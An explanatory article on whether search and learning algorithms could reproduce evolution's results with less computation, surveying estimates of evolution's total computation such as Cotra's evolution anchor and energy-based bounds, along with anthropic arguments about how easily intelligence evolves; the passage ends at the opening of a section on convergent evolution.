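# Whether machine learning can reproduce evolutionary progress with less computation

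## The claim and the ideas it rests on

Biological evolution is the change in the inherited traits of populations over many generations. Over about four billion years on Earth, it has produced eyes, wings, nervous systems and human intelligence without foresight. Since the 1970s, some computer scientists and philosophers have argued that search and learning algorithms can produce comparable results much sooner, and with far less computation than simulating evolution's history would take. Most of them had artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. They reasoned that if a blind process produced human intelligence, engineers should be able to produce something like it too.

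### Evolution as a search

A population evolves when its members differ, offspring inherit some of those differences, and some of the inherited differences affect how many offspring an individual leaves. Biologists call these conditions variation, inheritance and selection. Most inherited differences lie in the genome, the complete set of an organism's DNA. Mutations, which are changes in the DNA such as copying errors, create new variants, and sexual reproduction combines existing variants in new ways. Mutations are random with respect to whether they help, so few do. But a variant that raises the number of surviving offspring tends to spread, and later mutations occur in genomes that already carry it.

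Computer scientists describe this loop as a search through the space of possible genomes. DNA has four letters, so there are 4^1000, or about 10^602, sequences a thousand letters long, and no process could try more than a tiny fraction of them. Success therefore depends on where the good sequences lie in relation to one another. A fitness landscape assigns a fitness value (roughly, the expected number of offspring) to every possible genome. Biologists picture it as terrain in which neighbouring points differ by one mutation and height represents fitness. A population can climb a gradual slope through small improvements, but no such improvements lead to a peak that stands alone on a flat plain. A population can also get stuck on a local peak, where any one mutation lowers fitness even though a higher peak exists elsewhere.

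### Search on a computer, and its cost

An evolutionary algorithm runs the same loop in software. The programmer chooses a way to encode candidate solutions, such as a string of numbers that fixes the shape of an aerial, and writes a fitness function, which scores each candidate. The program generates a population of random candidates, then repeatedly scores them, discards the worse ones and copies the better ones with random changes, often mixing parts of two parents. It uses no information about the problem except the scores. Genetic algorithms, which encode each candidate as a string of symbols like a genome, are the best-known family.

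Gradient descent applies only to a system whose behaviour depends on a list of adjustable numbers, called parameters, and whose error on a task changes smoothly with them. Artificial neural networks are the main example. The gradient is a list of slopes, one per parameter, each giving how fast the error would rise if that parameter alone increased slightly. A training program computes all the slopes together, then changes each parameter slightly in the direction that reduces the error. In symbols, θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ is the list of parameters, L the error, ∇L its gradient and η the step size. Unlike evolution, gradient descent usually adjusts one system instead of a population, and it calculates the direction of each step instead of relying on random mutation.

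Comparing such methods with evolution requires a common unit of computation. One such unit is the floating-point operation (FLOP), a single addition, multiplication or similar step on numbers in the format that computers use for fractions and very large values. A machine's speed is measured in FLOP per second (FLOP/s). In *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?* (2012), Carl Shulman and the philosopher Nick Bostrom give a speed of about 10^16 FLOP/s for Japan's K computer, the fastest in the world when they were writing. A year has about 3 × 10^7 seconds, so the machine could perform about 3 × 10^23 FLOP in that time. An order of magnitude is a factor of ten, so a machine a thousand times faster is three orders of magnitude faster.

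The total computation a search needs is roughly the number of candidates it tries multiplied by the computation each trial takes. Shulman and Bostrom point out that scoring candidates typically takes the most computation in an evolutionary algorithm. In a search for intelligence, scoring plausibly includes simulating a brain as it develops, learns and thinks.

### From Moravec to Chalmers

Hans Moravec, a roboticist then at Stanford University, made an early and influential version of the claim in *Today's Computers, Intelligent Machines and Our Future* (Moravec, 1976). He argued that we should not expect to find a device in the living world if it is so hard to design that our technology cannot build it, and that if we do find it there, designing an equal is "not an impossibly difficult task". His examples of evolved intelligence ranged from octopuses and crows to whales, elephants and apes.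 He compared the situation with flight, which birds, bats and insects had shown to be possible. Once engineers had enough power for the weight, they surpassed the animals within a few decades. He thought AI in 1976 still lacked the computing power it needed, and he estimated that computers were a hundred thousand to a million times too slow to match human nervous systems at tasks such as seeing.

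In *The Compute Theory of Everything*, Samuel Albanie (2025) reads an earlier version of the essay, *The Role of Raw Power in Intelligence* (1976), mainly as a thesis about processing power. But Moravec also made an argument about search. To find the best assembly of parts, a designer usually has to examine a number of possibilities that grows exponentially with the number of parts. With 20 parts and ten options for each, an exhaustive search covers 10^20 assemblies. A designer who works in four stages of five parts, settling each stage before starting the next, examines about 4 × 10^5 and does some overall planning. The result will probably be less efficient than the optimum, but the designer reaches it much sooner. Moravec held that evolution worked this way, through amino acids, proteins, cells, organs and animals, and that technology does too.

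An early response to the draft, *Comments on "The Role of RAW POWER in INTELLIGENCE" by Hans Moravec* (1976), survives in a Stanford computer archive. It is unsigned but filed under the initials JMC, which suggests that the AI pioneer John McCarthy wrote it. The commentator doubted that the AI ideas of the time would yield human-level intelligence even with a billion times the processing power, and suspected that the computers of the time could achieve it if someone programmed them well enough. He also objected to an argument that favored neural nets because animals have them, writing that "not every possibility of design is also a possibility of evolution". This weakens the case for copying evolution's solutions but not the broader claim, since it leaves engineers with more options than evolution had.

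Moravec made the argument repeatedly, and Shulman and Bostrom cite versions from 1976, 1988, 1998 and 1999. In *The Universal Robot* (1991), he loosely compared the development of machines to the history of animals. He wrote that industrial machinery without computers had the flexibility of single-celled organisms, and that the best computer-controlled robots resembled the simpler invertebrates.

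Shane Legg's doctoral thesis, *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), treats artificial evolution as one of several possible routes to an intelligent machine, alongside theoretical work and the simulation of brains. Legg, who later co-founded the AI company DeepMind, wanted only to show that it is not obvious that all these routes will fail.

The philosopher David Chalmers (2010), in *The Singularity*, then reduced the reasoning to two premises. The first is that evolution produced human-level intelligence, and the second is that if evolution did so, then we can produce AI before long, by which he meant within centuries. He concluded that there will be AI before long unless something such as a disaster or a deliberate ban prevents it. He supported the second premise by arguing that evolution works without forethought, so people, who have it, should be able to do the same job much faster. An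 opponent could reply that evolution needed supernatural help, an immensely complex history that nobody could duplicate, or enormous luck. Chalmers answered by adding "mechanically and nonmiraculously" to both premises, which moves the dispute about luck into the first premise but does not settle it. He claimed only a prima facie case. He also disagreed with Moravec in that he thought the main bottleneck was software, not hardware.

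### Two arguments

Chalmers's second premise leaves open how people would produce AI. Shulman and Bostrom split the reasoning into two arguments, according to whether engineers are assumed to use evolution's own method. Both arguments rely on the claim that intelligence is "non-hard" to evolve, meaning that a smooth path of small improvements leads from primitive nervous systems to human-level brains, so that most planets with life eventually produce intelligence.

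In the argument from problem difficulty, evolution serves as evidence about the problem and not as a recipe:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is non-hard for evolutionary processes.
3. If the task is non-hard for evolution, then engineers should not find it extremely difficult to build a machine with human-level intelligence.
4. If building such a machine is not extremely difficult, someone will probably manage it before too long.
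5. So engineers will produce human-level machine intelligence before long.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms keeps the first two premises and replaces the rest:

1. Evolution produced human intelligence.
2. If it did, then producing human intelligence is non-hard for evolutionary processes.
3. Before long we will have computers fast enough for genetic algorithms to recreate, on a human timescale, the cumulative optimisation that natural selection performed in our past.
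4. So before long we will be able to produce, by running genetic algorithms, results comparable to some of evolution's, including human-level intelligence.

Both arguments assume that intelligence was not hard to evolve. Our existence doesn't establish this, because every intelligent species will find that intelligence evolved on its own planet. Their other weak points differ. The argument from problem difficulty is weakest where it moves from what evolution did to what engineers can do. It assumes that human designers are good enough at finding new tricks, and Shulman and Bostrom observe that the evidence for this has to come from outside the argument. They add that someone with enough confidence in designers would not need evolution as evidence, because such designers could solve even problems that blind search cannot solve. If its premises hold, the argument shows that, in the space of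 possible algorithms, one for human-level intelligence that can run on feasible hardware is not too hard to find.

The argument from evolutionary algorithms does not appeal to the ingenuity of designers in general, but it works only if the search takes a feasible amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom estimated that simulating the relevant nervous systems would take 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s sustained for a year, which would be out of reach even after another century of hardware progress at the rate they had seen. The argument therefore depends on how much of that computation a cleverer search could avoid. They thought the savings could be 5, 10 or 25 orders of magnitude and knew of no good basis for choosing among these figures. They doubted that the savings would be enough, and fell back on the argument from problem difficulty.

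### Where savings might come from

Legg conceded in 2008 that no computer in the foreseeable future could simulate evolution on the scale of a planet over billions of years. But he argued that evolving an artificial intelligence is a much smaller problem, and gave four reasons why it would take less computation.

An engineer can skip the early stages of evolution by supplying a virtual body and having the algorithm work only on the intelligence that controls it, starting with a simple body in a simple environment. Of the roughly 4 billion years since simple cells appeared, about 3 billion passed before multicellular life. Skipping them cuts the number of years to reproduce by a factor of four, less than one order of magnitude, but it cuts the number of organisms by far more, because microbes vastly outnumber animals with brains. Shulman and Bostrom cite a counterargument from Eric Baum's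 book *What is Thought?* (2004) that some developments that matter for AI came early, since the organisation of the genome is a valuable way of representing designs for an evolutionary search. If Baum is right, an engineer who skips the early stages has to supply an equally good representation by hand. Legg himself thought the choice of representation was often critical, and said that nobody knew which was best for an intelligent agent.

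An artificial fitness function could also reward intelligence alone, if someone can measure it. Natural selection, by contrast, favours whatever spreads genes, and intelligence helps with that only in some ways of life. Larger or better brains may use more energy and delay maturity, and in a very dangerous environment an animal may not live long enough to benefit from learning. Much of natural selection is driven by unrelated contests, such as the one between immune systems and parasites. Legg proposed to build a fitness function on his own universal intelligence measure. It would test agents on trivial pattern-recognition and interaction problems, then add harder ones while checking that the agents can still solve the easy ones. The measure was a theoretical definition and not a working test, and Legg said that its value as a fitness function was unknown.

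A closely related factor is the shape of the fitness function. Legg argued that even a search over very many variables can become relatively easy if the function is reliable and smooth and its slope generally points the right way, but that a deceptive function can make seemingly simple problems practically unsolvable. The size of this saving therefore depends on whether anyone can write a smooth test for general intelligence, and evolution's success does not show that anyone can.

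Finally, the search can start near a working design. Legg suggested starting with a model of the neocortex, the layered sheet of brain tissue that handles perception, language and planning, and using artificial evolution to correct the model's mistakes. Such a model would be closer to a solution than a random neural network, so he expected the search to become orders of magnitude easier.

Some of these savings overlap, so they can't simply be multiplied together. For example, a search that begins with a model of the neocortex has already skipped the origin of multicellular life, so counting both would count part of the gain twice. Artificial evolution can also stall, because strong selection reduces a population to close relatives of the fittest individual and leaves too little variety for further progress. Weaker selection avoids this but makes progress slower. Legg acknowledged that computing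 power might remain the biggest problem even if each suggestion cut the difficulty by several orders of magnitude, and he raised the possibility of using a worldwide network of donated machines.

Shulman and Bostrom also identified inefficiencies in evolution that a programmer could remove. Evolution keeps producing mutations that have always been lethal, and makes no use of statistical similarities between the effects of different mutations. A programmer might also score candidates in an abstract environment, such as a simple game, which would take far less computation than simulating whole lifetimes. If general intelligence could evolve only in a world as rich as ours, a computer would have to simulate that world, and doing so with complete physical accuracy would take an infeasible amount of computation. Shulman and Bostrom thought such accuracy was unlikely to be necessary, since an environment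 designed to reward reasoning should work better than a copy of nature.

### Three meanings of "reproduce"

The claim that a machine could reproduce evolution's progress may mean that it could rerun the process. A program would start with simple candidates, vary and select them over many generations, and arrive at something like an eye or a brain. The argument from evolutionary algorithms is about this version of the claim, and simulated evolution is the natural evidence for it.

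Reproducing evolutionary progress may instead mean reaching the same abilities by a different search. Moravec's aeroplanes are an example, since people built them without breeding gliding reptiles. Another would be a neural network that learned to see by gradient descent, without any examples or design taken from living things. The argument from problem difficulty allows for such routes, and Chalmers listed machine learning separately from artificial evolution as a way to AI.

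Reproducing evolutionary progress with less computation may also mean starting from evolution's products. Legg's tuned model of the neocortex would do this, and so does any system that learns from genomes, human text or other records of an earlier search. In these cases evolution, or later human culture, has already done part of the work.

Evidence for one of these is not automatically evidence for another. Suppose a model trained on natural protein sequences designs a new protein that works. This would show that the sequences contain usable information about what makes proteins function, and that training can extract it with little computation. It would be only weak evidence about how much computation it takes to find working proteins with no sequences to learn from. A simulation in which eyes evolve quickly would be evidence about the computation a rerun needs, but only for a task and an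 environment like the simulated ones, and it would leave open whether gradient descent could do better. The computation to be counted also differs. The total for a rerun includes every trial from the starting point onward. For a system trained on human writing, the training FLOP leave out whatever computation evolution and culture used to produce the writers and the text, and a comparison with evolution's total has to state whether it includes that computation.

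## How much computation evolution used

Estimating how much computation evolution used requires choosing what to count, such as the activity of every neuron or the motion of every atom, and converting it into FLOP. Published estimates range from about 10^37 to 10^60 FLOP, and most of that variation comes from the choice of what to count.

### Simulating every neuron

Shulman and Bostrom started with insects, of which about 10^19 are alive at any time. If each had as many neurons as a fruit fly, 10^5, there would be 10^24 insect neurons. They multiplied this by ten to include birds, reptiles, mammals, small crustaceans and other animals, for a total of 10^25. They intended this as a high estimate, since most of the smaller insects may have only a few thousand neurons. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10^7 people with fewer than 10^11 neurons each,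 or fewer than 10^18 altogether.

The next input is the computation needed to simulate one neuron, which depends on the level of detail. An extremely simple model takes about 1,000 FLOP/s. The Hodgkin–Huxley model, a set of equations for the electrical currents across a neuron's membrane, takes about 1.2 million FLOP/s. Models that divide each neuron into many compartments take 1,000 to 10,000 times more than the Hodgkin–Huxley model. Models that treat groups of neurons as single units take 100 to 1,000 times less than the simple model, or 1 to 10 FLOP/s per neuron. Shulman and Bostrom then assumed that a computer would replay a billion years of evolution in one year, a billion times faster than it happened.

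Multiplying these inputs gives the results below. The total is the required speed multiplied by the roughly 3 × 10^7 seconds in a year.

| Level of detail | FLOP/s per neuron | Speed for a one-year replay (FLOP/s) | Total (FLOP) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Groups of neurons | 1 to 10 | 10^34 to 10^35 | 3 × 10^41 to 3 × 10^42 |
| Simple neurons | 1,000 | 10^37 | 3 × 10^44 |
| Hodgkin–Huxley neurons | 1.2 × 10^6 | 1.2 × 10^40 | 4 × 10^47 |
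| Neurons with many compartments | 1.2 × 10^9 to 1.2 × 10^10 | 1.2 × 10^43 to 1.2 × 10^44 | 4 × 10^50 to 4 × 10^51 |

Shulman and Bostrom published a range of 10^31 to 10^44 FLOP/s. The upper end matches their inputs, but the lower end appears to be a thousand times too low, because it would require a model that simulates a neuron with one operation every thousand seconds. The error doesn't affect their conclusion, since 10^34 FLOP/s is even further out of reach than 10^31, but it matters when comparing their range with other estimates. Such comparisons should also use total FLOP rather than FLOP/s, because the speed required depends on how long the replay of evolution lasts. A ten-year replay would need a tenth of the speed of a one-year replay but the same total.

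### Cotra's estimate of 10^41 FLOP

The best-known figure comes from Ajeya Cotra, then a senior research analyst at the grant-maker Open Philanthropy. In 2020 she wrote a draft report on when to expect transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She estimated evolution's computation by multiplying the time since the first neurons appeared by the amount of neural computation happening at a typical moment. Sempere quotes the calculation at length in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*.

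Nearly all animals have neurons, so Cotra dated the first nervous systems to when animals split from other complex life, about 600 million years ago. That is about 2 × 10^16 seconds, which she rounded to 10^16.

Cotra's estimate of the computation at a typical moment, 10^25 FLOP/s, is based on nematodes, a group of small and extremely numerous worms. Between 10^20 and 10^22 of them are alive at any time, and she took the middle value, 10^21. She assumed that each worm's nervous system performs about 10^4 FLOP/s, which gives a total of 10^25 FLOP/s. For comparison, she calculated that 7 billion people at 10^15 FLOP/s each perform 7 × 10^24 FLOP/s, which is nearly as much. But the human population was far smaller for almost all of the period, while the number of tiny animals has probably stayed about the same. She therefore treated the average ancestor as a creature with a nematode's nervous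 system, living in a population of 10^21. Multiplying 10^25 FLOP/s by 10^16 seconds gives 10^41 FLOP.

Cotra explained the figure for the human brain in *Forecasting Transformative AI*, an interview with Filan (2021). Each synapse, the junction between two neurons, fires about once a second, and she counted each firing as 1 to 10 FLOP. Over the whole brain, this comes to about 10^15 FLOP/s. The brain has about a thousand synapses for every neuron, so computation inside neurons adds little unless each neuron does more than a thousand times as much as a synapse. People who find this too simple suspect that the brain does much more computation in places that nobody has properly counted. Counting synapses this way also fits the nematode figure, because the best-studied species, *C. elegans*, has 302 neurons and several thousand synapses.

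Cotra's total is about 3,000 times smaller than the one Shulman and Bostrom's inputs give for simple neurons, mainly because it is based on fewer neurons and less computation per neuron. At 302 neurons per worm, Cotra's 10^21 worms have 3 × 10^23 neurons, a thirtieth of Shulman and Bostrom's deliberately high count. Cotra's 10^4 FLOP/s per worm is about 33 FLOP/s per neuron, also a thirtieth of their figure for a simple model. The remaining factor of three is the difference between a billion years and Cotra's rounded 10^16 seconds.

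### Why Cotra treated it as close to an upper bound

In her report, Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative model with the methods of 2020. She used six biological comparisons, which she called anchors, and evolution gave the highest estimate. According to a summary by the research group Epoch AI, she gave the evolution estimate a weight of 10%. She gave 65% in total to three estimates that start from a neural network of roughly the brain's processing power, centred on values from 10^32 to 10^37 FLOP. An estimate that takes the number of parameters from the size of the human genome received 10%, and one that counts only the computation in a single brain from birth to age 32 received 5%. Cotra kept the last 10% for the possibility that all six were much too low. She told Filan that the resulting distribution covered about 22 orders of magnitude. In *Draft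 report on AI timelines*, she described her quantitative estimates as "very much in flux".

The argument for using evolution's total was that human-designed systems and training methods should be about as efficient as natural selection. Cotra also saw ways to do better, in a passage that a reader quotes in the comments on Sempere's post. The size of a natural population depends on how many animals its habitat can support, and nothing tuned it to save computation, so she thought natural populations were probably far larger than an efficient search would need. The signal from natural selection is also very noisy, because a capable animal can die by accident and a less capable one can thrive by luck. An artificial environment could test the desired behaviour with much less noise.

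Other considerations suggest that machine learning might need more computation than evolution did. Cotra told Filan that human designs often perform worse than their natural counterparts. Cameras, for example, are bulkier than eyes and take more energy to make. She allowed for this by assuming that a transformative model would need about ten times the brain's computation. An engineer's search could therefore use more computation on each trial than evolution did, even if it needed fewer trials. Cotra also expected some machine learning researchers to argue that the task would take substantially more computation than all animal brains had ever performed. She disagreed but thought the possibility deserved substantial weight. Her 10^41 is therefore a soft upper bound, which she expected a competent search to stay below, and not a proven limit.

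### Estimates from energy

The researcher Ege Erdil used a physical limit to estimate evolution's computation, which provides a check that does not involve counting animals. Landauer's principle states that erasing one bit of information takes at least kT ln 2 joules, where k is Boltzmann's constant (1.4 × 10^−23 joules per kelvin) and T is the temperature in kelvin. Dividing the available energy by this minimum gives the largest number of bits that all the physical processes on Earth could have erased. *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, by Ahuja and Schmidt, sets out Erdil's steps.

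Earth's energy budget from sunlight is about 4 × 10^24 joules a year. At 3 kelvin, close to the temperature of empty space, erasing a bit takes at least 3 × 10^−23 joules, so this energy could pay for about 10^47 erasures a year. Erdil then made four reductions:

- Earth's surface is at about 300 kelvin, which makes each erasure a hundred times more expensive and removes two orders of magnitude.
- Each FLOP probably took evolution 100 to 1,000 erasures, which removes two to three more.
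- Real physical systems use far more energy than Landauer's minimum, which removes four to five.
- Most of the sunlight does nothing for evolution, which removes two to three.

He settled on 10^36 FLOP a year, or 10^45 FLOP over a billion years. The reductions add up to 10 to 13 orders of magnitude, so the same reasoning allows any total from 10^43 to 10^46 FLOP.

Only part of this calculation is a physical limit. With the corrections for temperature and erasures per FLOP but without the other two reductions, the ceiling for a billion years is 10^51 to 10^52 FLOP. Estimates based on Shulman and Bostrom's most detailed neuron models come close to that ceiling, although nervous systems have used only a tiny fraction of the sunlight that has reached Earth. Simulating neurons in that much detail would therefore probably take far more operations than the neurons themselves performed.

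Ahuja and Schmidt replaced Landauer's minimum with human efficiency. In one version they divided the energy a brain uses by the FLOP it performs, and in the other they used the energy the whole body takes in as food. They reasoned that the average joule reaching Earth supported less computation than the average joule in a person, since about half of incoming sunlight reflects into space or warms the atmosphere. Applying human efficiency to all the energy reaching Earth should therefore give an upper bound. This gave 6 × 10^40 FLOP with the brain's efficiency and 2 × 10^40 with the body's, slightly below Cotra's figure. Their best guesses were much lower, about 9 × 10^37 and 2 × 10^37.

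The closeness of these bounds to 10^41 is weak evidence for that figure. A human brain runs on about 20 watts, so at 10^15 FLOP/s it performs 5 × 10^13 FLOP per joule. At that rate, Erdil's full energy budget would yield about 2 × 10^47 FLOP over a billion years. Ahuja and Schmidt's upper bounds are more than six orders of magnitude lower, so they must further reduce the energy counted or the efficiency assumed by a large factor, and the bounds depend on whether those reductions are justified. Both versions also require an estimate of the brain's FLOP/s, and the ones Ahuja and Schmidt cite range from 10^12 to 7 × 10^21. They warn that converting energy into FLOP in this way might be fundamentally flawed.

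*What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), a retrospective on Cotra's forecast, gives the evolution estimate as 10^45 FLOP, but Cotra's own figure is 10^41. Erdil's energy method also produced a total of 10^45 FLOP.

### The cost of the environment

Sempere argues that Cotra's total underestimates the computation needed to rerun evolution, because it counts neurons but leaves out the animals' environment. What a neuron does depends on what the animal senses, so a computer would have to simulate the surroundings as well as the brains. Even a program that learns the board game Go has to keep track of the board. Sempere thought the total could be too low by many orders of magnitude, but did not know by how much. Running the video game Minecraft takes hardware capable of about 5 × 10^11 FLOP/s, whereas simulating a planet as large as Earth with a complex atmosphere might be far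 beyond the supercomputers of the time.

Ahuja and Schmidt calculated totals from such examples. Running the Minecraft hardware for a billion years would take 5 × 10^27 FLOP, and running the computer behind one global simulation of the atmosphere for as long would take 4 × 10^29 FLOP. Both totals are negligible beside 10^41 FLOP, but they are lower limits on the computation a suitable environment would need, because neither simulation could provide sensory input for 10^21 animals. A single copy of Minecraft renders its world for very few players, and a model of the atmosphere contains no food, predators or mates.

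A commenter on Sempere's post asked how much computation a programmer could give to the environment before the total changed noticeably. If the neurons take 10^25 FLOP/s, adding 4 × 10^24 for the environment gives a total that still rounds to 10^25. Earth's surface is about 5 × 10^14 square metres, so each square metre would get nearly 10^10 FLOP/s. A square ten metres on a side would get nearly 10^12, about as much as a high-end graphics card provides. The commenter thought this was probably enough to simulate the physics in great detail. A programmer could save more computation by using a smaller planet with a larger habitable share, or by moving computation to wherever the creatures are.

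The same budget looks much less adequate when divided among animals. With 10^21 worms, each would get only a few thousand FLOP/s for everything it sees, touches and eats. Giving each worm the equivalent of a modest graphics card, at 10^11 FLOP/s, would raise the whole estimate by seven orders of magnitude, to 10^48 FLOP. The commenter doubted that the worms mattered and preferred to divide the budget among 10 billion human-sized creatures. Each would then get about 4 × 10^14 FLOP/s, enough for nearly photorealistic surroundings. But worms supply almost all the computation in Cotra's estimate, so leaving them out would also remove most of the 10^25 FLOP/s for neurons. A rerun that needs worms would also have to simulate their environment.

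Sempere answered that creatures moving between squares would complicate the boundaries, and that a program that skips empty regions must still keep the world consistent and store its state. Another commenter pointed out that simulating environments may not become cheaper as fast as training does.

In her report, Cotra assumed that running the model, rather than simulating the environment, would take most of the computation in training. This is clearly true when the environment is text or images. She was less sure about richer simulated worlds but still thought it likely, because game-playing programs and the games they played took similar amounts of computation at the time. One commenter suggested that a rerun of evolution might consist of fairly simple games played for an enormously long time, without elaborate physics.

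The disagreement is over how little detail a simulated world could have and still let intelligence evolve, and nobody has a good way to find out. Ahuja and Schmidt, who spent about 15 hours on the question, considered simulating only what the senses can detect, but this would leave out microorganisms, which have strongly influenced the evolution of animals that cannot see them. They also noticed that using a smaller, simplified world would remove the estimate's appeal, which is that it is based on something evolution actually did.

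*Examining Evolution as an Upper Bound for AGI Timelines*, by the blogger Meandering Moose, goes to the other extreme and counts every atom. It multiplies 10^10 people by 10^28 atoms each, then by 10^6 to cover other living things and their surroundings, and by 10^16 seconds. At one FLOP per atom per second, this comes to 10^60 FLOP. Ahuja and Schmidt object that the factor of 10^6 has no stated basis and that one FLOP is almost certainly far too little, since a simulation has to calculate how atoms affect one another. The result is also a million times larger than the roughly 10^54 bits that the energy from a billion years of sunlight could have erased at Earth's temperature. It therefore describes the computation needed to simulate the Earth in great detail, and cannot be an amount that the Earth performed.

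### Neurons, organisms and molecules

Other estimates count organisms, which gives the number of trials but not the computation in each. Shulman and Bostrom cite Eric Baum's very rough estimate that between 10^30 and 10^40 creatures have ever lived. Baum used the figure to argue that evolution cannot have worked by brute force, because even 10^40 trials would cover almost none of the possible genomes.

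Cotra's assumptions can be used to convert a count of organisms into a count of FLOP. If a nematode lives for about 10^6 seconds, or 12 days, then 10^16 seconds contain 10^10 generations and 10^31 worms. Each worm's nervous system performs 10^10 FLOP in its lifetime, so the total is again 10^41 FLOP. Including bacteria would greatly increase the count of organisms without changing the neural total, because bacteria have no neurons. Shulman and Bostrom put the number of bacteria and similar single-celled organisms alive today at 4 to 6 × 10^30, which exceeds Baum's lower figure for all of history.

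Cells also perform computation in a broader sense, by processing the information in DNA. *Why We Do Not Evolve Software?* (Yampolskiy, 2018) collects estimates of this computation as part of an argument that evolving software takes too much computation. One estimate starts with 5.3 × 10^37 base pairs of DNA in all the cells on Earth. If cells transcribed all of it at once, at 30 bases per second, they would perform about 10^39 nucleotide operations per second. The computer scientist Matt Mahoney, whom Yampolskiy quotes, counted copying instead. He assumed 10^31 cells with 10^6 base pairs each, dividing about every 10^6 seconds for 3 billion years, and arrived at 10^48 copy operations. Including transcription and protein synthesis raises this to about 10^50.

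Yampolskiy compared these figures with the peak speeds of the ten fastest supercomputers of 2018, which ranged from 10^16 to just over 10^17 FLOP/s, and concluded that the computation needed was far out of reach. The comparison mixes units, because copying one letter of DNA is not a floating-point operation, and a computer can copy a file of a million letters almost instantly. Most of Mahoney's 10^50 operations kept cells alive and dividing, which a program that evolves neural networks does not have to reproduce. Yampolskiy also quoted an estimate of about 10^12 successive generations since life began, which measures how many sequential steps evolution took, regardless of how many organisms were alive at each step.

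The best possible search could need less computation than any of these numbers. An animal's neural activity is part of the computation used to test its genome. A programmer with a quicker test could use far less computation on each trial without losing anything the search needs, and a programmer with a better method of choosing new candidates could run fewer trials. Evolution's neural total also includes the activity of an enormous number of worms and insects that no human descends from.

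Rerunning evolution could also take more computation than the neural total. A commenter on Sempere's post pointed out that simple organisms solve fairly complex problems without neurons, using processes spread over many cells, and that the immune system does something similar. Evolution may also have been lucky on Earth, in which case a typical rerun would need more attempts. Ahuja and Schmidt report that Erdil put the correction for luck at between zero and six orders of magnitude, which would raise Cotra's estimate of 10^41 to at most 10^47.

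Ahuja and Schmidt summarise Jennifer Lin's review of Cotra's report. Lin proposed to estimate directly how much computation the search would take, by defining the set of brain designs that evolution could have explored and calculating how much various algorithms would need to find a generally intelligent one. The computation needed to try every design would be an upper limit. Lin offered no number, because nobody knows how to specify the set. Real brains have more complicated wiring than the artificial networks of 2020, and that wiring changes during an animal's life.

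## Whether Earth's history shows that intelligence is easy to find

Estimates of evolution's computation, such as Cotra's 10^41 FLOP, cover a single planet on which evolution produced human intelligence. If most planets like Earth never produce it, a typical rerun would fail, and the computation needed for one success would include all the failed runs. If each run has a chance p of success, the first success takes 1/p runs on average. At 10^41 FLOP a run, the expected total is 10^42 FLOP if p is one in ten and 10^47 FLOP if p is one in a million.

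We cannot infer from Earth's history how likely a planet with life is to produce human-level intelligence, because observers can only find themselves in places where observers evolved. Philosophers call this bias an observation selection effect. Shulman and Bostrom give the extreme example of a universe in which only one in 10^1000 planets with life produces human-level intelligence. People on that planet would look back on an unbroken series of evolutionary successes, just as they would if nearly every planet with life produced such intelligence.

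In *What can evolution tell us about the feasibility of artificial intelligence?*, Shulman contrasts intelligence with sonar. If sonar were extremely hard to evolve, we would probably live on a planet without it, so its presence on Earth is good evidence that it is not extremely hard to evolve. Suppose sonar exists on either 1% or 100% of planets with observers like us, and the two figures start out equally likely. Finding sonar on Earth then makes 100% a hundred times as likely as 1%. The same inference fails for intelligence, because observers like us would find intelligence on their own planet however hard it is to evolve.

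### Two rules for reasoning from one's own existence

How much we can infer about p from our existence depends on a disputed question in probability. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption (SSA), you should treat yourself as a random draw from your reference class, the group of observers you count yourself among. The Self-Indication Assumption (SIA) adds that, other things equal, your existence is a reason to favour hypotheses on which many observers exist.

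Shulman and Bostrom show the difference with an imaginary coin toss. God tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, he creates ten people, in rooms numbered 1 to 10; if it lands tails, he creates a thousand people, in rooms numbered 1 to 1,000. Nobody can see the other rooms. You know how the experiment works, and then you learn that your room number is 10 or lower.

Under SSA, you begin with even odds. If the coin landed heads, you were certain to be in rooms 1 to 10, but if it landed tails, the chance was 10 in 1,000. The probability of heads is therefore (1/2 × 1) / (1/2 × 1 + 1/2 × 1/100) = 100/101, or about 99%. Under SIA, you begin by favouring tails 100 to 1, because tails creates a hundred times as many people. Learning your room number then shifts the odds towards heads by a factor of 100, which makes them even.

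The two rules give very different results for the evolution of intelligence. Under SSA, with a reference class of evolved intelligent beings, every member of the class finds that intelligence evolved on its planet, however easy or hard that is, so this fact alone does not change the odds that intelligence evolves easily. Under SIA, those odds rise by a factor of about 10^1000 relative to a hard scenario in which intelligence evolves on one planet in 10^1000, because a universe where it evolves easily has about that many times as many observers like us. Someone who accepts SIA should therefore be almost certain that the hard scenario is false, even if all other evidence favoured it by a trillion trillion to one.

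SIA does not imply that intelligence evolves as easily as possible. If intelligence always evolved quickly, few observers would find, as we do, that it took 4.5 billion years on their planet and that they see no one else in their galaxy. Shulman and Bostrom conclude that SIA is compatible with intelligence being some orders of magnitude rarer than once per solar system. They also describe a serious drawback of SIA, which is that anyone who accepts it and gives any finite chance to a universe with infinitely many observers like us must become certain that we live in one.

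*On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (Brewer, Lewis and Goodman, 2026) proposes a rule that falls between these two. It multiplies the probability that someone with your exact memories exists by the probability of being that person out of everyone who exists. A larger population raises the first probability and lowers the second in proportion, so its size cancels out. The result depends only on whether any observers exist at all. For N suitable planets, each with a chance p of producing observers, that probability is 1 − (1 − p)^N, which is close to 1 when p is well above 1/N and close to zero when p is well below it. Our existence is then evidence that p is at least about 1/N, and of little else. Under this rule, a chance of one in 10^1000 is plausible only if the universe has about 10^1000 suitable planets. The observable universe has about 10^24 stars, but the whole universe may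 be far larger.

### Octopuses, crows and elephants

Under SSA, the selection effect guarantees that each innovation our intelligence required evolved at least once among our ancestors, but not that any of them evolved twice or in other lineages. Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages develop the same ability independently, is therefore much better evidence of how easily evolution finds these innovations than our own ancestry is.

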